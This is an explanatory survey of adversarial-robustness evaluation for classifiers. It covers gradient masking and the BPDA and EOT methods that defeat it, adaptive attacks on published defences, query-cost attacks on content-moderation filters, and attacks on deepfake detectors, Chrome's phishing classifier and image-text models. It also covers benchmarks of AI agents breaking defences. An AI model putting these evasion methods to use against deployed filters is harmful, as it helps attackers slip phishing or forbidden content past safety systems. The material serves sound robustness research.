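Attacks usually miss adversarial examples that exist because of gradient masking, which means that the model's gradient does not lead to the example. Defensive distillation masked gradients, and so do models so confident that their cross-entropy gradients round to zero. Many later defences also masked gradients, some on purpose and others by accident. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe three mechanisms in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A defence may contain a step with no useful derivative, make random choices each time it runs, or use a computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

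Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that were said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscating the gradients that attacks follow. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, and the robustness claimed for them held up.

### Steps without a useful derivative

A defence might round every pixel value to the nearest 0.1 to erase small perturbations before classification. Like the rounding defences that RobustBench excludes, this leaves PGD with no gradient to follow. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) keeps the rounding on the forward pass, which computes the prediction, but replaces it with a smooth function on the backward pass, which computes the gradient. Rounding changes its input only slightly, so the simplest replacement is the identity function,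 which has derivative 1.

The earlier linear classifier has margin 2a − b + 0.5c − 0.3. At the point (0.6, 0.4, 0.2), BPDA gives the gradient (2, −1, 0.5), as if there were no rounding. An L∞ step of 0.16 against this gradient gives (0.44, 0.56, 0.04), which the defence rounds to (0.4, 0.6, 0). The margin is then −0.1, so the label is wrong. Without the rounding, the margin would still be 0.04, so the defence has made this input slightly easier to attack. An attacker who removed the rounding from both passes would see the positive margin and wrongly conclude that the attack had failed.

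Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to keep 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031. BPDA, using a smooth ramp in place of each jump in the encoding, reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. The defenders had trained their model on a weaker attack, so it had not learned to resist this one.

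### Random choices

A randomised defence computes something different on each run, so a gradient from one run may be wrong for the next. Suppose a defence picks one of two networks at random for every prediction, and the slope of the loss with respect to one pixel is +3 in one network and −1 in the other. The average slope is +1, so the attacker should raise the pixel's value to increase the loss. An attack that uses the sign of a single gradient raises it half the time and lowers it the other half, so it makes no progress on average. Averaging ten gradients before taking the sign gives the right direction about 95% of the time.

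This technique is called expectation over transformation (EOT). It works because the gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients. One of the nine defences randomly resized and padded each image, and its designers dismissed an attack over many random patterns as computationally impossible. The strongest attack in their paper reduced ImageNet accuracy to 32.8%. EOT reduced it to 0.0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if all ten runs gave a wrong answer.

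That stricter count guards against errors that happen by chance. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined a randomised classifier that got unaltered test images wrong on 5% to 10% of runs. At a 5% error rate, an attacker who submits the same unaltered image 100 times has a 99% chance of seeing at least one error.

### Long computations

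Some defences try to clean, or "purify", an image by running a network many times before classification. The gradient has to pass back through every run. If each of 200 runs halves the gradient, it shrinks by a factor of about 10⁶⁰ and becomes too small to represent in single precision. If each run multiplies it by 1.5, it grows by a factor of about 10³⁵.

PixelDefend uses a generative model to purify each image, replacing it with a more probable one nearby. Its paper claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, and argued that attacking the whole system was impractical because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. BPDA avoids both problems by treating the purification step as if it returned its input when computing gradients, and it cut accuracy to 9%.

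The attacker can also limit the search to images that the purifier should leave unchanged. Defense-GAN replaces each MNIST image with the closest one that its image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. A perfect purifier would have left these images unchanged, but the actual one altered them enough to spoil the attack. Athalye and colleagues then switched to BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images, the only partial success among the seven.

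Diffusion-based purifiers such as DiffPure add noise to an image and then remove it over many steps, so they combine randomness with a long computation. The robust accuracy measured for such a defence depends on whether the attack follows the gradient through every step or approximates it, and on how many random runs it averages over, so a report needs to give both details.

### Warning signs

An evaluator can often detect gradient masking without knowing its cause. Most of the signs in this table come from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

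| Sign | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| A query or transfer attack beats a white-box gradient attack | Adversarial examples exist, but the gradient does not lead to them |
| One gradient step beats many | The longer attack gets stuck or heads the wrong way |
| Accuracy stays above zero with no limit on the change | The attack is faulty, since it could replace the whole image |
| Accuracy hardly falls as ε grows | The attack cannot use the extra room |
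| Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack misses | The gradient attack is weaker than guessing |
| The model is more accurate under attack than without it | The gradient points backwards, or the evaluation has a bug |

The thermometer encoding paper's own results showed the first sign that its white-box attack was missing adversarial examples. The defended model kept 80% accuracy under that attack, but only 67% on adversarial images made on an ordinary adversarially trained model.

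When more iterations don't improve an attack, the reason is harder to identify. The gradient may be zero, but Doldo and colleagues found that fixed-step PGD also stops improving on adversarially trained models because it cycles through the same points. If the model's accuracy is still falling when the run ends, the attack needs more steps.

These signs do not catch every faulty evaluation, so it helps to try the attack on a model known to have adversarial examples. One test keeps the defended network but retrains its final layer so that every test input has a nearby input with a different label. Any failure to find an adversarial example is then due to the attack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) applied this test to the defence's original evaluation, and the attack passed only 60% of the time.

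### Why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

After 2018, most papers on new defences began to include adaptive attacks, which are designed for the defence being tested. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences and defeated all of them, although nearly all had already been tested this way. Defenders had often reused an adaptive attack that had worked on an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own. The successful attacks used only known techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, but no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences.

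The k-winners-take-all defence shows why attacks can miss adversarial examples. In each layer it keeps only the strongest signals, in this case the top tenth, and sets the rest to zero. If two signals of 0.50 and 0.49 fall on either side of the cutoff, a tiny change to the image can swap them and send a different pattern to the next layer. The loss therefore looks like small plateaus with sudden jumps between them. The gradient describes the current plateau correctly but gives no information about the jumps, which matter far more.

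The defence's paper tested transfer attacks and PGD with at most 40 steps, but no direct query attacks. Tramèr and colleagues first tried PGD with 400 steps, but the loss jumped up and down and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then averaged the local slope over 20,000 random perturbations around the image at each step, which smooths out plateaus in the loss and shows its overall trend. With 100 steps at 8/255, this attack reduced the accuracy under attack of an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network from a claimed 13.1% to 0%, and that of an adversarially trained one from 50.0% to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone gives far higher accuracy than 0.16%, so adding the defence removed the robustness it was meant to improve.

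Xiao's model, from the earlier comparison of AutoAttack's components, uses the same defence, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.50%. The two tests may have used different trained networks, but the gap suggests that even AutoAttack's combination of gradient attacks and Square Attack missed many adversarial examples. The adaptive attack evaluated the network about two million times per image, far more than AutoAttack allows.

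An attack can also miss adversarial examples because a detector recognises the kind of image it produces. One of the 13 defences added noise to each input and rejected it if the logits changed in an unusual way, and its paper claimed to detect 71.4% of adversarial examples. The detector could recognise images from PGD, which have abnormally high confidence, and images from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which are so close to the boundary that a little noise changes their label. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the attacked image's logits match those of an ordinary image from another class, averaging over the noise. Their attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of the images.

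### Sabre

Sabre, published at a leading security conference in 2024, cleans images before an adversarially trained network classifies them. Its paper claimed to cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 29% to 11%. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, defeated the original code and three revisions, each with one small change:

| Version | What was wrong with the gradient | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
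|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BPDA replaced a gradient that already worked | Remove BPDA | 0% |
| First revision | A rounding step had a backward slope | Add BPDA | 0% |
| Second revision | Rounding to eight levels gave a zero gradient | Skip the rounding during the search | 0% |
| Third revision | The gradient led away from adversarial examples | Reverse the steps | 4% |

BPDA hurts an attack when the real gradient is useful, so the fix for the original code was the opposite of the fix for the first revision. In the first revision, the rounding function returned a rounded value minus a small multiple of its input, so its slope was slightly negative between jumps. L∞ PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so even a tiny negative slope moves every pixel a full step in the wrong direction. Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 model for this revision himself, using the published code, because the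 defenders had not yet released one.

The Sabre paper already contained several warning signs. It reported about 93% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which allows an attacker to turn every image solid grey. On a speech dataset, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20-step PGD. The paper also reported about 30% accuracy for a competing defense, adversarial training, on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, when the correct figure is around 90%.

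According to Carlini, the defenders accepted that his first attack worked but said rounding had always been part of the defence. They later released a version without rounding and said it matched the original experiments. Carlini is the only source for this account, but the code changes are public.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

This 2024 defence makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and takes a prediction from several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax then combines the predictions by rescaling the scores and taking the third-highest for each class, so that no single layer can dominate. The defence's paper claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training.

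Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its official code and tested it on 100 images per dataset at 8/255. Each of the three rows after plain PGD adds a change to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Replace CrossMax with an average during the search | 32.6% | 22.2% |
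| Average gradients over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Change the loss, with more steps and more averaging | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Replacing CrossMax made the largest difference on CIFAR-10. The model with CrossMax replaced is an almost identical surrogate that is easier to optimise, so this is in effect a transfer attack. With 100 images, the sampling error on the final CIFAR-10 figure is about ±6 points, small compared with the 51-point drop. The result doesn't cover the larger, adversarially trained versions in the defence's paper, because the defenders had not released them.

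The defence had seemed credible partly because unlimited attacks on it produced recognisable pictures of the target class, as they do on many robust models. The test shows that a model can have this property and still be easy to fool.

In the first version of the attack report, a bug made each stage of the attack measure its budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so perturbations could grow to ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defenders, found the error. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program. Failed defences have continued to appear on leaderboards, as the corrected RobustBench results for MeanSparse show.

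### Does reinforcement learning stop gradient attacks?

Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers with reinforcement learning (RL). The network picks a label, partly at random, and gets a reward only if the label is correct. The table shows the accuracy of their six-layer CIFAR-10 networks.

| Attack | Ordinary | RL | Adversarial training | RL and adversarial training |
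|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the network itself | 5.0% | 55.8% | 5.0% | 48.6% |
| Images made on the ordinary network | 5.8% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 30.9% |
| Images made on the adversarially trained network | 7.2% | 7.9% | 5.7% | 22.6% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 15.4% | 16.7% | 24.9% | 36.3% |
| Last column of AutoAttack results | 11.6% | 12.0% | 19.6% | 32.4% |

A classifier trained with reinforcement learning (RL) alone looks robust only under plain PGD, where its accuracy is 55.8%. That test used an L2 budget of 7.0, fourteen times RobustBench's, so accuracy that high was already suspicious. Adversarial images transferred from other models lower it to about 8%, a clear sign of gradient masking, and Auto-PGD removes nearly all of the advantage. Zou and colleagues similarly conclude that RL hides adversarial examples without removing them.

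Zou and colleagues found that successive gradients during PGD had a cosine of about 0.8 on the ordinary network but about −0.2 on the RL network. Consecutive steps on the RL network therefore partly cancelled out, which may have slowed the attack. They also attribute the slowdown to smaller gradients, but PGD normalises the gradient before each L2 step, so its size alone can't slow the attack. Their theorem limits how far one PGD run can raise the loss, but it doesn't rule out that a different attack could succeed.

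The gradient-free test is weaker than it appears. The last column of the AutoAttack table probably gives accuracy after all four attacks combined, although Zou and colleagues treat it as the result of Square Attack alone. Accuracy never rises from one column to the next, and two neighbouring columns are identical for all four networks, as would happen if each attack ran only on the images that earlier attacks had failed to fool.

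Combining RL with adversarial training is more promising, since it kept a lead of about 13 points over adversarial training alone under AutoAttack. But the combined network's accuracy was 22.6% on images made on the adversarially trained network, compared with 48.6% under PGD on its own gradients, so its gradients mislead attackers too. Zou and colleagues left attacks designed for RL-trained networks to future work, so the lead is provisional until someone tries one. RL training also took about 15 times as long.

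### The case for a fixed test

Defenders have reasons to prefer a fixed test. For an adaptive attack, someone must study the defence and try several ideas. The result depends partly on the tester's skill, so defences tested by different people are hard to compare. The attack on k-winners-take-all took enormous computation, and the bug in Zhang and colleagues' first report shows that attackers make mistakes too. Defenders who test their own work also have little incentive to find the attack that defeats it.

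These objections justify running AutoAttack on every model, but AutoAttack alone is not sufficient. The claim that a defence is robust means that no attack within the threat model works, so one successful attack refutes it, however much effort the attack took. Athalye and colleagues add that making an attack ten times slower does not make a model more robust. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a complement to adaptive attacks.

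Few defences have survived adaptive testing. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) names adversarial training and randomised smoothing. Adversarial training scales poorly to large models and doesn't carry over to other threat models. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and can prove that the majority label is stable, but usually only for changes too small for people to see.

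### Can AI agents break defences?

If AI agents could design adaptive attacks, testing defences would take less work and depend less on individual skill. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 working implementations of published image defences, plus 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return adversarial versions. It breaks a defence if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half the original level. Even AutoAttack would not meet this threshold on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy it reduced from 87.14% to 44.04%, so a perfect score may be impossible.

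General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The benchmark's designers then built an agent that works through four stages, so its results were achieved with some help. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, the agent got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. It made a one-step attack work on 13 and broke 11 with a multi-step attack. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never found the right fix. Old software was another obstacle, since no model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Each attempt cost about $0.50 to $4, depending on the model.

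The conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), reports higher scores:

| Attacker | Real defences broken | Simplified defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

The two Claude models scored almost the same on the simplified code, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. Testing on simplified code alone would have missed most of that progress. Both versions of the benchmark predate the strongest current models, so 37% probably underestimates what agents can now do. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, and proposes such automated searches as the minimum test for any defence.

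## What do these results say about deployed systems?

Robust accuracy helps an operator assess a deployed classifier only if the norm reflects the changes that matter. The norm often fails to do so, because a change within the perturbation budget can alter what a person sees, and many harmless edits exceed the budget. Query counts are useful only if they reflect what an attack costs, and they often don't, because some queries cost an attacker far more than others.

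### When the true class changes within the budget

RobustBench assumes that no change within its budget alters an image's true label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues tested this assumption on their own CIFAR-10 model, which leads the leaderboard. Under AutoAttack, the model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it already misclassified without an attack. Three people and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images and rated their confidence as high or low. The people then labelled the unaltered versions.

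An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 attacked images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of that class. The other invalid images no longer showed anything clearly.

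Because of invalid images, raising robust accuracy is useful only up to a point. Suppose a perturbation within 8/255 turns an image of a horse into one that plainly shows a bird. A classifier can pass the robustness test on the horse image only by labelling the bird a horse too.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would label 90.46% of the 10,000 attacked images correctly, assuming they make no mistakes on the 7,371 that the network got right. They attribute the missing 10% to invalid images, but that share seems too high. The estimate implies that people correctly labelled about 64% of the 2,629 images the network got wrong, which the paper puts 25% below their accuracy on the unaltered versions. If that means percentage points, people also mislabelled about 11% of the unaltered versions, which would account for about 3 of the missing 10 points.

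Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the human estimate rises to 96.46%. The correction can only raise the network's score, because it removes only images that the network got wrong. The three raters also belonged to the research team, so the exact share of invalid images is uncertain, but the examples refute the assumption that the label never changes.

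### How far scaling could go

The same paper estimates how much robustness larger models and more data could bring. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, then fitted the loss under attack with

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving a loss of E. With perfect synthetic images, E corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%.

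Reaching the human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 processors. This estimate extends the curve to several hundred million times the computation used to train the current leader, which was a little over 10²¹ operations, and it assumes one family of networks and one training method. It is good evidence that scale alone will not bring this method to the human level, but much weaker evidence about other methods. The 90% ceiling and the human estimate are both uncertain, so their close match may be partly a coincidence.

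### Harmless changes outside the budget

Robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 doesn't show how a classifier will respond to shifts, rotations or stickers, which can change individual pixels by much more than that. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes no difference to a person, but where black meets white, it changes a pixel by its full range, about 32 times the budget. A small rotation does the same along nearly every sharp edge. A sticker covering 5×5 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image changes only 2.4% of the pixels, but it can change each of them completely.

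Adversarial training offers little assurance about changes that the defender did not foresee. Mądry's MNIST network, trained against L∞ changes, kept almost no accuracy under Square Attack with an L2 budget of 3.0, even though only the norm had changed and the attacker was still adding small numbers to pixels.

### Programs and sentences

Pixel budgets work as well as they do because almost any small change to a photograph gives another photograph. But changing one byte of a program may stop it from running, while adding thousands of bytes that it never uses may not change what it does. Following a gradient may also produce a list of features that no working program has. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study of Windows malware, therefore accepts gradient attacks on such features only if someone can make the changes in a real file.

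Network traffic has similar constraints. Suppose an intrusion detector records 10 packets, 5,000 bytes in total and an average of 500 bytes per packet. A gradient attack might raise the total without changing the packet count or the average, but no real traffic could produce those three numbers.

In text, changing "now" to "not" in "the treatment is now effective" alters one letter and reverses the meaning, while replacing several words with synonyms may alter dozens of letters and preserve it. A limit on the number of changed characters could therefore allow the first edit and rule out the second. Tests on data other than images must check that the program still works or the sentence still means the same, which is harder to automate than comparing a number with ε.

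Such constraints can weaken attacks considerably. In *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022), the more realistic evasion attempts lowered the performance of phishing website detectors by 3% to 10%, and some detectors showed no significant loss under the most realistic attacks.

### What a query costs

The comparisons of query attacks treated every query as equally expensive. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is wrong for filters that look for forbidden content. A query that the filter lets through looks like ordinary use. A query that it flags may lead to a suspended account. They therefore define the cost of an attack as

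cost = (all queries) × c₀ + (flagged queries) × c_f

where c₀ is the base cost of any query and c_f is the extra cost of a flagged one. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they guess that c_f is 1,000 to 10,000 times c₀. Facebook, for example, restricts an account after seven violations but lets a user upload 1,000 photographs to one album.

Half or more of the queries in existing decision-based attacks are flagged, because the attacks probe both sides of the boundary. Debenedetti and colleagues also redesigned several attacks to cross the boundary less often. The redesigned attacks measure the distance to the boundary in small steps from the permitted side, so each measurement takes many more queries but only one is flagged. The table gives the median numbers of queries needed to bring the median change down to 10 in L2 or 8/255 in L∞ on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The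 rows for redesigned attacks are calculated from the reported ratios.

| Norm | Attack | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Opt Attack | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| L2 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| L2 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| L2 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| L2 | Opt Attack, redesigned | about 1.7 million | 686 |
| L2 | HopSkipJump, redesigned | about 1.1 million | 611 |
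| L∞ | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| L∞ | RayS | 328 | 244 |
| L∞ | RayS, redesigned | about 390 | 103 |

Counting only flagged queries does not change the order of the original attacks, but including the redesigned versions does. Opt Attack moves from last place in L2 to ahead of the original HopSkipJump, because 98% of its queries measure distances and the new search suits that task. The Boundary Attack doesn't measure distances in this way, so it can't easily benefit from it.

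By the formula above, the redesigned HopSkipJump is cheaper than the original only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one. The redesigned Opt Attack is cheaper than the original HopSkipJump only if that ratio exceeds about 6,300. Both ratios lie within the guessed range, so neither redesign is clearly cheaper than the original HopSkipJump. The redesigned RayS is cheaper than the original RayS under almost any realistic assumption, since it needs only about 60 extra queries to avoid 141 flagged ones.

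*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that the redesigned attacks count only flagged queries and can use millions of unflagged ones for every hundred flagged. It proposes attacks that count both kinds, weighted by a chosen ratio.

Counting flagged queries also changes how other families of attack compare. Existing score-based attacks usually start from the forbidden image, so nearly all their queries are flagged until they succeed. A transfer attack from a public surrogate needs no flagged queries during its search, which partly makes up for its lower success rate. An attacker who trains a surrogate on the target's answers loses some of that advantage, because the training set must include forbidden images.

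### Watching for runs of similar queries

A service can also examine queries as a sequence instead of one at a time. A query attack sends hundreds or thousands of slightly altered copies of one picture, whereas most users upload pictures that differ greatly from one another. A detector can store a compact summary of each recent query, compare each new query with the stored ones and raise an alarm when too many are nearly the same. Debenedetti and colleagues cite two defences of this kind, published in 2020 and 2022, but did not test their own attacks against them.

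A detector that compares new queries with past ones tries to make the search for adversarial examples impractical, but it doesn't remove those examples from the classifier. The operator has to store past queries and set a threshold that tolerates honest users who send several photos of the same scene. The detector also can't stop a transfer attack that submits a single image. Researchers have since defeated some published detectors, so claims about new ones need adaptive testing, just as claims of robust accuracy do.

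### Tests on commercial systems

Early transfer attacks on digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google showed that remote hosting alone does not prevent an attack, but digit classification is an easy task. Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a harder target, a commercial detector of sexual images that returns a score from 1 to 5. They used 200 ImageNet images that another classifier had marked as unsafe for work, and counted an image as flagged if it scored 4 or 5.

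RayS reached a median L∞ change of 32/255 with 172 flagged queries, and the redesigned version needed 79. That change is visible and eight times the budget RobustBench uses for ImageNet, but it did not alter what the images showed. The commercial detector was much harder to evade than the research models. Debenedetti and colleagues think this is because it accepts only 8-bit images, so the attack can't measure improvements smaller than 1/255. Most published decision-based attacks rely on far smaller differences. The service did not penalise flagged queries, so the test measures only the detector, not the moderation system around it.

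Google's Chrome browser includes an image classifier that warns users about phishing pages. In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, Miao and colleagues (2023) report that their altered phishing pages bypassed the classifier completely while still looking convincing. Chrome's phishing protection was widely used, showing more than 3.5 million warnings a week in July 2022. The result comes from a targeted test by specialists, and Google may have changed the classifier since.

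These studies show that commercial classifiers have adversarial examples too, but not how often an attacker would succeed against a whole service, where other checks may catch what the classifier misses.

### Deepfake detectors

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested how well attacks work when the attacker knows less about the target. They trained five detectors of manipulated faces on the FaceForensics++ dataset and attacked them at an L∞ budget of 9/255. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), four-step PGD and FPBA, which was designed for such detectors and alters both pixels and image frequencies. The table gives the share of attacked images that the detectors misclassified.

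| Attacked images | Source of gradients | FGSM | FPBA | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | The target itself | 71.7% | 85.8% | 99.6% |
| FaceForensics++ | A different detector | 56.5% | 59.9% | 89.8% |
| Celeb-DF-V2 | The target itself | 48.4% | 45.5% | 65.1% |
| Celeb-DF-V2 | A different detector | 49.2% | 51.5% | 66.7% |

PGD transferred well between detectors, losing only about ten points on FaceForensics++. However, all five detectors were trained on the same data, which a real attacker might not have.

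The Celeb-DF-V2 rows are harder to interpret. Serrano and colleagues trained every surrogate and target on FaceForensics++ and took only the attacked images from Celeb-DF-V2, although they present these rows as cases where attacker and defender have different data. The rates also include images that the detectors would have misclassified anyway. There were probably many of these, because the detectors' AUROC on unaltered Celeb-DF-V2 images was only 79.8%.

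PGD's drop to 65.1% success is also odd, because the attack still used the target's own gradients. An attack that breaks nearly every image in one collection should break most images in another, so the drop may come from how the experiment handled the second collection. The results are better evidence about transfer between architectures than about unfamiliar data.

Serrano and colleagues then retrained the detectors with adversarial examples from all three attacks. On FaceForensics++, the average success rate for attacks made on the same architecture fell from 85.7% to 1.1%. These attacks were generated against the original detectors, not the retrained ones, so this is a transfer test from an ordinarily trained copy, although Serrano and colleagues call it white-box. The same kind of test made Mądry's CIFAR-10 network look almost immune. The retrained detectors could be far weaker against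 attacks that use their own gradients.

Leaving one attack out of training suggested how well the detectors might resist an unfamiliar one. The omitted attack succeeded on 29.7% to 35.7% of images, even though it used the same norm and budget as the others. On Celeb-DF-V2, training on all three attacks raised the average success rate from 53.0% to 59.1%.

### Models that describe images

Image-text models take a picture and a question, and they answer in words. An attacker can still run PGD on the pixels to raise the model's loss on the correct answer, and the model can then describe the altered picture wrongly.

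In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked two models whose weights are public, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. They measured accuracy on questions from VQA v2, a standard collection of questions about photographs. The attack lowered the accuracy of both models. Llama was less accurate before the attack but lost less accuracy, especially at larger budgets.

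Llama's smaller drop is not enough to show that it is the more robust of the two models. As with ordinary classifiers, we also need to compare each model's accuracy under attack.

Both models are also older than today's leading systems. Most leading systems have private weights, so an outsider would have to attack them using transfer or queries. A white-box result on an open model shows that the model is vulnerable, but not that the same altered picture would work on a closed model.

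### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that real attackers use simple tactics and have little need for the methods researchers study. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm caused by AI systems, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a commercial phishing detector based on deep learning. In July 2022 alone, it gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, which it passed to human experts. The vast majority looked unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found simple tricks known for decades. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness* (2024), a study of detectors that compare a page's appearance with known brands, likewise lists removing the logo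 among the simple strategies attackers use.

Another case study describes Facebook's spam filter, which has four layers. The upper layers block attacks on a large scale, including those that rely on many queries, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The attacker may never learn which layer rejected a message, or may get no immediate answer. A decision-based attack needs a clear label for each query, so it would get little usable information from this system.

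The last case is a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit a solution. The third-place team needed 608 and was the first to submit. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing pages. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that query counts leave out people's time, which is a major part of what an attack requires. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none included human effort.

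The evidence that attackers use simple methods is fairly strong, but the evidence that they don't use gradients is weaker, partly because the study looked at phishing pages on which the detector was uncertain. A good adversarial example can make a classifier confidently wrong, and such a page would not have reached the experts. Grosse and colleagues, in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, could assemble only 32 AI security incidents, and note that public reports often omit crucial information about the company and the system. In the slides for their conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument for network intrusion detectors, but it cites this earlier work for the absence of real cases.

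Researchers who run worst-case tests can reply that they are measuring reliability rather than predicting attacks. If, for most test images, a search finds a misclassified image very close by, the classifier has not learned the task as well as its ordinary accuracy suggests, whether or not anyone exploits the fault. Attackers can also find such faults without gradients, which only make the search faster. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, much as Square Attack does.

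The other reply is that attackers may become more capable. The Chrome study shows that specialists can defeat a widely used classifier, and an attacker with enough to gain could hire them. Tools also reduce the human effort that Apruzzese and colleagues identify as the main burden on attackers. AI agents already break some published defences without expert help, although so far they have done this on research code, not on layered commercial systems.

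An operator has reason to test against both kinds of attacker. If most current attacks use missing logos and unfamiliar page designs, raising robust accuracy at 8/255 will stop few of them, and more varied training data may help more. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, who are more common. Relying on them is reasonable for a spam filter that runs on the company's own servers and reveals little. It is much riskier for a model that runs in a browser or on a phone, because an attacker can copy the model and compute its gradients.
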